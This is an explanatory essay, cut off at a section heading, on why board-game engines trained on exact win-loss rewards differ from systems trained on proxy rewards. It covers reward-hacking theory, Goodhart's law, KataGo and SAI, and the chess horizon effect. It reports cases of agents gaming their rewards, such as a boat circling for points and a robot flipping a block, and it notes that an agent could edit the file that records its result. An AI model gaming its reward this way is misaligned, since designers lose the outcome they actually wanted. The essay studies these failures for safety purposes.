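# Exact win-loss rewards in board games and proxy rewards in general AI training

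## What a reward, an objective and a proxy are

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and the training process adjusts the program so that its actions bring higher rewards over time. Designers choose the reward, and their choices differ widely between projects. DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its program for chess, shogi and Go, using only the result of each game as the reward. OpenAI trained an agent for the boat-racing game CoastRunners on the points that the game awards. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the boat learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race.

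AlphaZero and the boat program both became good at raising their reward, but only AlphaZero learned the skill its makers wanted, and it played better than any human player.

Some people argue that because superhuman game engines optimise about as hard as any trained system without exploiting flaws in their reward, hard optimisation may be safe elsewhere too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) defends nearly the opposite view, that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation of a general-purpose AI system will become harmful, so developers need to limit how far they optimise it. How much the engines' record matters to this dispute depends on exactly what their designers rewarded.

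### Policies, returns and rewards

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and today it is usually a neural network. A chess policy takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one move, while a stochastic policy spreads it over several, so it may choose different moves in the same position.

To compare policies, researchers use expected return. The return of a single run is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less, and the expected return is the average over all the ways the run might go:

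J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, the r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In chess, if a win earns +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, with no discounting and no other rewards, then the expected return is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A program that wins 60 per cent of its games, draws 30 per cent and loses 10 per cent has an expected return of 0.5.

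The true objective is what the designers want done, whether or not anyone has written it down as a formula. An exact reward ranks every possible policy in the same order as the true objective, though the numbers themselves can differ. Chess tournaments give 1 point for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, which ranks all policies in the same order as +1, 0 and −1. Football's 3, 1 and 0 rank some policies differently. A player who wins half the games and loses the rest scores the same as a player who always draws under chess scoring, but scores more under football scoring. A reward of +1, 0 and −1 would therefore be exact for a designer who cared about chess points, but slightly off for one who cared about football points.

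A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for the true objective, and can differ from it. According to OpenAI, people often end up using "imperfect but easily measured proxies" because capturing exactly what they want is difficult or infeasible. Even where an exact reward exists, it may be hard to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues note that a reward which matches the task's real measure of success is often sparse, for example 1 on success and 0 otherwise. An unskilled agent may go a long time without receiving the 1, so experts substitute a denser reward, which they find largely by trial and error. For large AI models, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers build the reward from human annotations, from labels that other AI systems supply, or from verifiers, which are programs that check an output.

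*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells a case in which a reasonable proxy failed. The designers of a simulated robot wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, so they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raises the bottom face and is much easier than stacking. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when an agent raises its reward in a way that fails the true objective. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. A slightly wrong reward can therefore look harmless until the algorithm improves.

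### When raising one reward can lower another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. They call a pair of rewards hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the expected return on one reward and lowers it on the other. If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable. A move that raises the proxy return and leaves the true return unchanged does not make the pair hackable.

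The table illustrates this with invented returns for three policies. The last row adds a fourth policy, which tosses a weighted coin at the start and then follows either A or C to the end.

| Policy | True objective | Crude proxy | Refined proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.4, otherwise C | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The crude proxy fails because a move from B to C raises it from 2 to 5 while the true return drops from 6 to 0. The refined proxy ranks A above B above C, as the true objective does, so no move among those three policies can raise it and lower the true return. Including the coin-tossing policy makes the refined proxy and the true objective a hackable pair, because a move from B to the coin toss raises the proxy from 2 to 4 while the true return falls from 6 to 4.

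The refined proxy ranks the policies in the right order but gets the relative distances between them wrong. On the true objective, B is worth as much as a coin toss that picks A with probability 0.6, but on the proxy that probability is only 0.2. Any coin toss that picks A with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 therefore beats B on the proxy but is worse than B on the true objective. This disagreement disappears only if the proxy also gives B a 6. Once agents can mix their behaviour, a proxy is safe only if it matches the relative distances between policies as well as their order.

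Skalse and colleagues use this argument for policies that can depend on the past, which a policy must do to remember its coin toss. They need a longer proof for stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. That proof uses the fact that expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the (discounted) number of visits the policy makes. Each reward therefore defines a slope over the space of possible visit counts. Unless the two slopes rise in the same direction, some change in the visit counts raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

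Stated precisely, their result is that if two rewards are unhackable and non-trivial over the set of all stationary policies, including stochastic ones, they must rank those policies identically. A trivial reward gives every policy the same expected return. The theorem holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions, whatever the rules for moving between states. The paper's abstract puts the result more loosely, saying that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Taken literally, that would make even an exact reward hackable, which the theorem does not imply.

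As long as a board-game engine can only play the game, a win-loss reward ranks every way of playing as the designers do, so optimisation cannot raise the reward while lowering performance on the designers' objective. It follows mathematically that such an engine will not game its reward. Because its reward is not a proxy, its good behaviour is hardly evidence about proxies.

A designer who lacks an exact reward can sometimes avoid the theorem's result by narrowing the set of policies. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem covers both sets. A finite set of policies can help. In their example, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, which the owner values equally. If the reward counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable.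 If it counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. The first pair is unhackable only because the robot's options are limited. If the robot can also clean the bedroom on a coin toss, it can switch from cleaning the attic and kitchen to always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom half the time, which raises the reward from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the owner's value from 2 to 1.5.

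Skalse and colleagues prove that, on a finite set of policies, any reward generally has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor identical in its ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof used without stating: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also extends the definition from rewards to world models, the internal simulations in which some agents plan. A program with an exact reward may still go wrong because its simulation ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. Chess programs that look ahead with the actual rules also avoid this problem, at least in predicting what a move does to the board, but few tasks outside games provide such exact rules.

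A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a behaviour with low proxy reward and very good true results against a proxy just as much as one with high proxy reward and bad true results. In their example, a dishwashing agent might in principle solve climate change. That possibility makes the pair of proxy and true reward hackable, but no one should expect training to produce such behaviour. They also report that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice up to 2022, though they cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

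*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more leniently. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. The two definitions can differ on the refined proxy in the table. It is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, but the policy that scores highest on it is A, which is also truly the best, so full optimisation ends well. A training run that started at B and stopped at the coin toss would still end with a lower true reward than it started with. Whether a proxy does harm can thus depend on where training stops, which is not a concern with an exact reward.

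### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

The theorem establishes when a proxy can mislead, but not how. People usually explain how with Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers.

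Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. It occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread, a candidate who measures 4 has an expected true value of 2. That is still better than the expected value of 1 for a candidate who measures 2, so selecting for a higher proxy still helps.

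Whether a higher measurement indicates a higher true value depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds, in the same simple model, only a weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are more common than very large true values. Among the very highest measurements, a higher measurement then goes with a lower true value.

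In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between the proxy and the objective no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can bear, so its readings predict damage well in ordinary weather but not in a hurricane. This failure is harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart because the designer has seen only the ordinary range, and the proxy has passed every check that anyone could make beforehand.

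Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure raises it without improving what it is supposed to track. Test scores and learning normally go together, but a teacher who changes the marks in the register raises the scores without teaching the students anything. Less blatant cases are probably more common, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives one from language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a learned reward may come to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

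Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with goals of its own. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as doubtful history, the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to kill them for the money, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. A designer who trains an agent on a proxy is in a similar position to the authorities, with the reward as the bounty. The comparison holds even if the agent intends nothing, because training strengthens whatever behavior collects the reward.

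An exact reward removes the noise that separates a proxy from the objective (regressional Goodhart) and the extreme range where a proxy stops tracking the objective (extremal Goodhart). It does not by itself stop anyone from altering the recorded reward, just as a perfect exam does not stop a teacher from changing the scores.

### Exactness, the task boundary and unfamiliar situations

The first thing to ask about any trained system is whether its reward is exact, and the answer depends on the range of behaviour considered. A win-loss signal is exact if the program can only play legal chess. If the program could also edit the file that records the result, it could record a win without winning the game, and the same signal would become a proxy even though its code had not changed.

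A second question is therefore whether the agent can act outside the task. Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers commonly assume the agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task. This holds for an agent in a sealed simulator, but in the wider world the specification has a physical form, such as a reward function on a computer or a preference in someone's head, and an agent may be able to affect it. They imagine a traffic system that can score well by giving useful directions, or equally well by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach. The task boundary is the limit on what an agent can act on, and the rules of the game set that limit for a program whose only output is a legal move.

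A policy trained on an exact reward may still do badly in situations it did not train on. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues compares policies that already exist. It does not show which policy training will find, and training covers only a tiny share of the positions that can arise in chess or Go. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin that always lies at the far end of a game level may simply learn to run to the far end. The reward is exact, the agent cannot affect anything outside the game, and its score is perfect as long as the coin stays put. If the coin is somewhere else, the agent may run straight past it. The reward function would correctly score that run as a failure, but this can correct the policy only if such runs occur in training.

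## Training AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero on the result of the game

A program that plays both sides of a board game generates its own training positions, and the rules determine the reward for each one. DeepMind used this approach to train its Go programs. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

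The first version, AlphaGo, began by imitating people. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how the team trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it picked the human player's move 57 per cent of the time. Predicting human moves is a proxy for playing well, so the team added a second stage in which the network played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. This stage, they write, adjusts the policy towards "the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". The retrained network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the one trained only to imitate.

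A year later, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the human games and trained AlphaGo Zero from random play. For comparison, they trained a second network of the same design only to predict human moves. That network matched professionals' moves 54 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for the self-play network, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than 24 hours of training.

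### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Given a position s, the network returns a probability p for each of 362 moves, one for every point on the board and one for passing. It also returns a number v, between −1 and +1, that estimates the result for the player to move. Since these games have no draws, a v of 0.6 means an 80 per cent chance of winning.

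Before each move of a self-play game, the program looks ahead with a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a path of moves and replies from the current position, and at every step it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of simulations that have taken it. The sum is the total N for all moves from that position, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The search tries moves with a high P early. As a move's visits increase, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mainly on Q. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program averages the result into Q for every move along the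 path. If the position ends the game, the program uses the actual result instead.

The program then turns the visit counts into probabilities, π, and chooses its move from them. For the first 30 moves it chooses in proportion to the visits, to get varied games, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities for the current position, so that self-play keeps testing moves to which the network gives low probability. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, π can serve as a target for p.

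When the game is over, the program labels each of its positions with z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the real result and the predicted one. The second multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for it, adds up the products and changes the sign. This term is smallest when the network's probabilities, p, equal the search's, π. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters. This penalty makes the network less likely to memorise its training games, and its weight, c, is only 0.0001.

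Suppose the network gives v = 0.2 in a position from which the player to move went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the search split its visits 70, 20 and 10 per cent among three moves and the network had given them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the second term is 0.89. It would have been 0.80, its minimum, if the network had matched the search. Training adjusts θ to reduce both terms. Over many games, the squared error is smallest when v equals the average result, which is the expected return.

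Only the first term of the loss contains the result of the game. The result trains the value estimate v, v guides the search, and the search trains the move probabilities p. So for most of a game the search maximises a learned estimate of the reward, and that estimate can be wrong even though the reward is exact. Every finished game corrects the estimate for the kinds of position that self-play visits, but it may stay wrong elsewhere, and opponents later exploited such errors in the Go program KataGo.

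Training rewards only the result of the game, not capturing stones, holding corners or any other sign of good play. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and influence. A reward for captures would have reinforced its early focus on them.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied the same loss to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In its program, AlphaZero, z can be 0 for a draw, so v estimates the expected result instead of just the chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero had used a new network for self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best network so far. AlphaZero has no such test. It trains a separate network for each of the three games,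 updates that network continuously, and sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

The AlphaZero paper also suggests why searching on an imperfect v works so well. Traditional chess programs use a minimax search, which assumes that each side picks its best move according to the program's evaluation. Silver and colleagues point out that minimax passes the largest evaluation errors up to the current position, whereas errors tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions. Minimax is therefore prone to regressional Goodhart each time it chooses a move. Averaging also has a drawback, which showed in AlphaGo's one loss to Lee Sedol.

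### How a board becomes a result

To compute z without human judgement, DeepMind used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a compact version of the rules of Go that a computer can apply to any board. A player's score is the number of points their stones occupy plus the number of empty points that reach only their colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of adjacent empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. *The game of Go*, Tromp and Taylor's own page on the rules, credits John Tromp with this idea. The game ends after two passes in a row.

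Black moves first, so White receives 7.5 points of compensation, called komi, in the matches. If Black ends with 184 of the 361 points and White with 177, White's total is 184.5 and White wins by half a point. When every point belongs to one of the players, margins change in steps of two, so with one more point for Black and one fewer for White, Black wins by 1.5.

Human players usually stop earlier and agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them. Tromp-Taylor scoring has no such agreement. Suppose Black surrounds a connected area of ten points with one hopeless white stone in the middle. People would remove the stone and give Black ten points. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the nine empty points reach both colours and count for nobody, while White gets one point for the stone. To get all ten points, Black has to capture the stone before the game ends. This doesn't lower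 Black's score, because a black stone placed inside the area still counts as one of the ten points.

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues explain that they used Tromp-Taylor scoring in training because the rules people play by do not define a score if a game stops before the borders are settled. They scored the matches under Chinese rules, so the training reward differed slightly from the one in competition. Both methods count stones and surrounded points, so they give the same winner if the program captures dead stones before passing.

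Early resignation makes z a less exact record of the result under the rules. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned self-play games that its search evaluated as lost, and training recorded a loss without the game being played to the end. If the evaluation was wrong, z was wrong too, and the network was trained on that error. DeepMind played 10 per cent of the games to the end to measure how often a resigning player could still have won, and set the resignation threshold to keep that share below 5 per cent.

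AlphaGo Zero's training games also stopped after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, and the program scored the board as it stood. AlphaZero did the same in Go but recorded chess and shogi games that exceeded the limit as draws. A player in a lost chess position could therefore get a 0 instead of a −1 by prolonging the game past the limit. Under Skalse and colleagues' strict definition, this makes the training reward and the real result a hackable pair. The practical effect was probably small, since DeepMind based the limit on the typical length of a game.

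### What the engines achieved

DeepMind reported these results:

| Program | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, one machine | Other Go programs | 494 | – | 1 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | Fan Hui, European champion | 5 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4 | – | 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days' training | AlphaGo Lee | 100 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days' training | AlphaGo Master | 89 | – | 11 |
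| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaGo Lee was the version that played Lee Sedol in March 2016, and AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals 60–0 online. Stockfish was a champion chess program, and Elmo was a champion shogi program. The last row involves the weaker of the two AlphaGo Zero programs because DeepMind did not repeat the 40-day run with AlphaZero.

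AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and its strength rose smoothly throughout the run. A longer run with a larger network and 29 million games instead of 4.9 million produced a stronger program. In these results, optimising the reward harder never made the programs worse at winning, which is what one would expect when the reward measures exactly what the designers want.

### Winning by half a point

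Under this reward, a win by half a point is worth exactly as much as a win by a hundred. Suppose White is choosing between two moves late in a game, with these invented chances:

| | Safe move | Risky move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% | 90% |
| Margin if White wins | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| Margin if White loses | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Expected result | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Expected margin for White | 0.48 | 17.5 |

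An engine trained on wins and losses should choose a safe move over a riskier one that could win by more. This suits designers who want it to win matches, because the reward measures exactly what they want. Designers who wanted large victories would see the same choice as a failure of the reward, which is only a proxy for their goal.

The engine may also give up points without gaining any safety. If ten moves all win, they all earn +1, so the reward doesn't favor the one that keeps the most territory. The choice then depends on small errors in v or on the network's tendencies. Morandin, Amato and colleagues write in *SAI* (2020) that AlphaGo is known to play suboptimal moves in the endgame (suboptimal only in terms of points), and they attribute this to the win-loss reward.

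A narrow result alone does not prove that an engine wasted points. After 70 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played a game against itself that White won by half a point. DeepMind described the game as balanced throughout, with several battles.

A loss by one point also counts the same as a loss by fifty. In game 4 of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo fell behind and started to play moves that made its position worse. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* singles out moves 87 and 161, which made threats that Lee could easily answer. Such a move loses points or removes a later opportunity.

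Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, blames the way the search handles replies. AlphaGo could find the correct answer to its own threat, but in some of its simulations the opponent ignored the threat and played elsewhere. Suppose that ordinary moves leave a 5 per cent chance of winning, while the threat leaves 3 per cent if the opponent answers it and 80 per cent if not. If a tenth of the simulations ignore the threat, its average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 80 = 10.7 per cent, so it looks about twice as good as an ordinary move, even though it is worse against a professional who will certainly answer it.

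If Kierulf is right, these moves lowered AlphaGo's chance of winning, and therefore its expected reward, so they were not reward hacking. The problem was an error in the estimate that the search was maximising. A longer search would reduce the error, because the simulations would concentrate on the correct reply. The reward did contribute, however, by giving AlphaGo no incentive to protect its score once its estimated chance of winning was low.

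Kierulf discusses a remedy that SmartGo already used. The program adjusts the komi in its own favour until it has a good chance of winning, then plays sensible moves to win under that komi. It will still be a few points behind under the actual komi, but it can benefit if the opponent makes a mistake. He doubted that this would work well for AlphaGo, because its value network had learned which side was winning but not by how much. KataGo and SAI both learned about the margin as well.

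### KataGo's term for the score

KataGo learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) also trains its network to make additional predictions, including the final score and which player will own each point of the board, because the network otherwise learns only who won from a whole game, and that result is noisy. If a player lost because the network misjudged one corner, a wrong ownership prediction identifies that corner, but the result alone does not. Without these extra predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

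Those predictions affect what the network learns, and Wu also changed what the search maximises. For a final margin of x points, KataGo's utility is

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first part is the ordinary +1 or −1. In the second, b is the width of the board, c sets how much the score matters, and π is the number 3.14159…, not the search's probabilities. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin its network predicts. The arctan curve is steep near x₀ and flattens far away from it, which encourages the program to pick up likely extra points but not to gamble on an enormous win. The final margin is unknown during a search, so KataGo averages the second part over a bell curve with the mean and spread its network predicts.

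Wu wanted KataGo to be useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games, in which the weaker player gets free moves at the start. An engine that evaluates moves only by the chance of winning is poorly suited to both. Someone reviewing a game wants to know that a move lost three points, even if the game was already decided. And a strong program that starts a handicap game far behind may rate every move as losing, leaving it little basis for choosing among them.

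The score term can change which of the two moves above KataGo chooses. If we set b = 19 and x₀ = 0 and apply the formula directly to the possible margins, then with c = 0.5 the safe move has an expected utility of 0.99 and the risky one 1.02, so KataGo would choose the risky move. With c = 0.4, the risky move drops to 0.98 and the safe move stays at 0.99, so KataGo would choose the safe move. Wu used c = 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main run and 0.4 afterwards.

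With either setting, every win has a higher utility than every loss, because the score term cannot add or subtract more than c. But for a designer who cares only about winning, KataGo's utility can still favour the wrong gamble, as the refined proxy discussed earlier can.

KataGo also differs in playing its self-play games to the end without resignation, which Wu says gives less biased training targets. To save time, the program searches less deeply once one side's chance of winning has stayed below 5 per cent for five turns, and it keeps fewer of those positions for training. KataGo can still learn from these positions because good and bad moves can lead to different scores even after the winner is clear.

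### SAI's imaginary handicap

Morandin and colleagues looked for another way to pursue points in their program, SAI, which they trained on a small 9×9 board. They argue that the score itself would probably make a poor reward, because one point can change the winner and make training unstable. Instead, SAI's network learns how the chance of winning depends on bonus points. For a player with x bonus points in position s, that chance is

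τ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board before any bonus, and β measures how certain that lead is. Both depend on the position. Suppose White is 7 points behind on the board but receives 7.5 points of komi, and so leads by half a point. If β is 10, as it might be when little is left to decide, White has a 99 per cent chance of winning. In an unsettled position where β is 0.1, a lead of 20.5 points after komi gives White only an 89 per cent chance.

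SAI can then evaluate positions as though its lead were smaller than it is. If it imagines giving away ten points, the half-point lead becomes a near-certain loss, while the 20.5-point lead still has a 74 per cent chance. The program now prefers the larger lead. Two settings, λ and μ, control the size of the imaginary handicap. For λ, SAI finds the number of bonus points at which its chance of winning from the current position would be

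λ · 0.5 + (1 − λ) · τ(k)

where k is the real komi from its side. It does the same for μ and then scores each position in the search by its average chance of winning between those two numbers of bonus points. With both settings at 0, SAI plays simply to win. With both at 1, it treats every position as evenly balanced and fights for each point. When it is behind, the same method gives it imaginary help, as SmartGo's does.

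Morandin and colleagues tested what the extra points cost. Three strong SAI networks played White against themselves, and White used the handicap only while its estimated chance of winning was above 50 per cent. The averages were:

| λ | μ | Games won | Average margin in those wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 |

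Pursuing points therefore lost games between equal players. Against a much weaker network, the mildest setting raised White's average winning margin from 7.5 to 17.7 points with no measurable loss in games won, 97.7 per cent against 97.2. The strongest setting raised the margin to 36.2 points but cut wins to 90.7 per cent. An engine that plays only to win can therefore miss points it could have gained with almost no effect on its chance of winning, at least against a weak opponent.

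Morandin and colleagues also compared SAI with Leela Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaGo Zero's method and does not take the score into account. Each played White against the same weak network, and two strong amateurs judged 20 wins by each program without knowing which had played. Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI, with λ = 1 and μ = 0, by 16.0. The judges found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's games and in 18 of SAI's. But Leela Zero won 359 of 400 games against SAI on the same settings. The judges saw only a small sample of games on a small board, and as amateurs they may have missed errors that professionals would see.

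## Chess programs that optimised piece counts and the horizon effect

AlphaZero's search maximises an estimate of the result, which its value network learned from finished games. Earlier chess programs maximised an estimate that programmers wrote by hand, and its largest part was a count of the pieces on the board. The count is a proxy for the chance of winning, and programs of the 1970s and 1980s sometimes failed to win from winning positions because they pursued it.

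### Counting pieces a few moves ahead

In principle, a program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to checkmate or a draw, but chess has far too many lines. White has 20 legal moves at the start, and players usually have more later. The developers of Stockfish, AlphaZero's opponent at chess, estimate in their FAQ that a program searching this way at millions of positions per second would see only 8 or perhaps 10 half-moves ahead, where a half-move, or ply, is one move by one player.

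Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a program could stop its search before the game ends and score the positions it has reached. Course notes from the University of Vermont quote his remark that chess has "no known simple and exact evaluating function". An exact function would return only a win, a draw or a loss. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, explains that an approximate one has a more or less continuous range of values. The simplest approximation gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts one total from the other. Programmers usually add smaller terms, such as how safe the king is and how freely the pieces can move. They call the whole formula a static evaluation because it scores a position without playing any further moves.

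The program then works backwards from these scores by minimax. Suppose it has two possible moves. The opponent can answer the first with replies that score +3 or −1 for the program, and the second with replies that score 0 or +1. The opponent will pick the lower score, so the first move is worth −1 and the second 0, and the program plays the second.

Piece values make a reasonable proxy because a player with an extra rook can usually use it to win more pieces and eventually give checkmate. *Learning to Play Chess* describes KnightCap, a program that began with an evaluation containing only piece values and had a rating of 1650 on internet chess servers. It adjusted its evaluation over three days and 308 games, and its rating rose to 2150. A player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95 per cent, so piece values alone left out a good deal that matters for winning.

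### How a program loses a rook as well as a queen

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world correspondence chess champion, identified a more basic problem, which he named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). He traced it to the interaction between the static evaluation and the rules for ending the search. In his doctoral thesis a year later, he wrote that for such a program "reality exists in terms of the output of the static evaluation function". Anything the evaluation cannot detect when the search stops does not affect the choice of move.

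Suppose a program searches six half-moves ahead and finds that it cannot save its queen, which the opponent will capture on the sixth. It also finds that it can first offer a rook, which the opponent has to take. The offer and the capture use up two half-moves, so the loss of the queen is delayed to the eighth, beyond the end of the search.

| Choice | Points lost within six half-moves | Points lost in the end |
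|---|---|---|
| Let the queen go | 9 | 9 |
| Give up the rook first | 5 | 14 |

The program gives up the rook because losing 5 points looks better than losing 9. Two half-moves later, the loss of the queen is back within the search depth, and the total loss is now 14 points. If the program can delay the capture again by giving up a bishop, its search will count a loss of only 8 points, but the program will lose 17 once the queen is captured.

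Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through a similar case with a three-ply search. A white bishop has nowhere safe to go. If it retreats, Black advances a pawn to trap it, and the search finds the loss. But if White first pushes a pawn that Black captures, and only then retreats the bishop, the search stops before Black's trapping move. The program therefore gives up the pawn without saving the bishop. On its next turn it finds the bishop still in danger and gives up a rook for a black bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, turning a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

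People could also provoke the error deliberately. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of his 1983 article, Friedel (2020) shows how to save a lost endgame against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer of the time. If White takes a black knight immediately, Black's king advances and Black's pawns win. If White instead moves the king to a square from which it can still capture the knight later, the computer gives up two pawns, one after the other, to delay the capture, and the game is a draw.

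Berliner called these delaying moves the negative horizon effect. In the positive horizon effect, a program takes a gain too early because it can't search far enough to find a better version. In one of his positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. A program searching three plies pushes the pawn at once, since Black must give up a knight to stop it. White then has to win with only a bishop and a knight, a notoriously difficult checkmate. Two preparatory bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, would have let White promote the pawn to a queen without allowing that exchange.

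### Goodhart's law or too little calculation

These programs' search optimised the piece count at every move, although the count was not strictly a reward because the programs did not learn from it. The table above shows the same reversal that Skalse and colleagues use to define a hackable pair. Switching from the first choice to the second raises the program's evaluation from −9 to −5 but lowers the final balance from −9 to −14.

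Optimisation makes this error much more common than chance would. In most positions where a player is a rook down, they are not also about to lose a queen, but a search for the highest count will favour the few lines that end just before the queen falls. Of the four mechanisms, causal Goodhart is the closest, because the sacrifice raises the count by delaying the loss of the queen without making her any safer. In Friedel's trick, an opponent also deliberately exploits the measure, as in adversarial Goodhart.

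In another sense, the program just does not search far enough ahead. An eight-ply search with the same piece values would find the loss of 14 points and let the queen go. Planning further ahead would not help the Lego robot in the same way, because its flipped block would still score highly. The piece values correctly measure what the chess program loses, but the program applies them before the losses are over.

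Searching much deeper does not correct every error in a piece count. Berliner describes an endgame that White can win with one extra pawn, but which would be a draw if each side had one more pawn and the two added pawns blocked each other. White is one pawn ahead in both positions, so a program can tell them apart only by searching almost to the end of the game or by using an evaluation that accounts for blocked pawns. A program that traded pieces to reach the drawn endgame would be following a bad proxy even if it calculated every move of the trade correctly.

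### Quiescence search and deeper search

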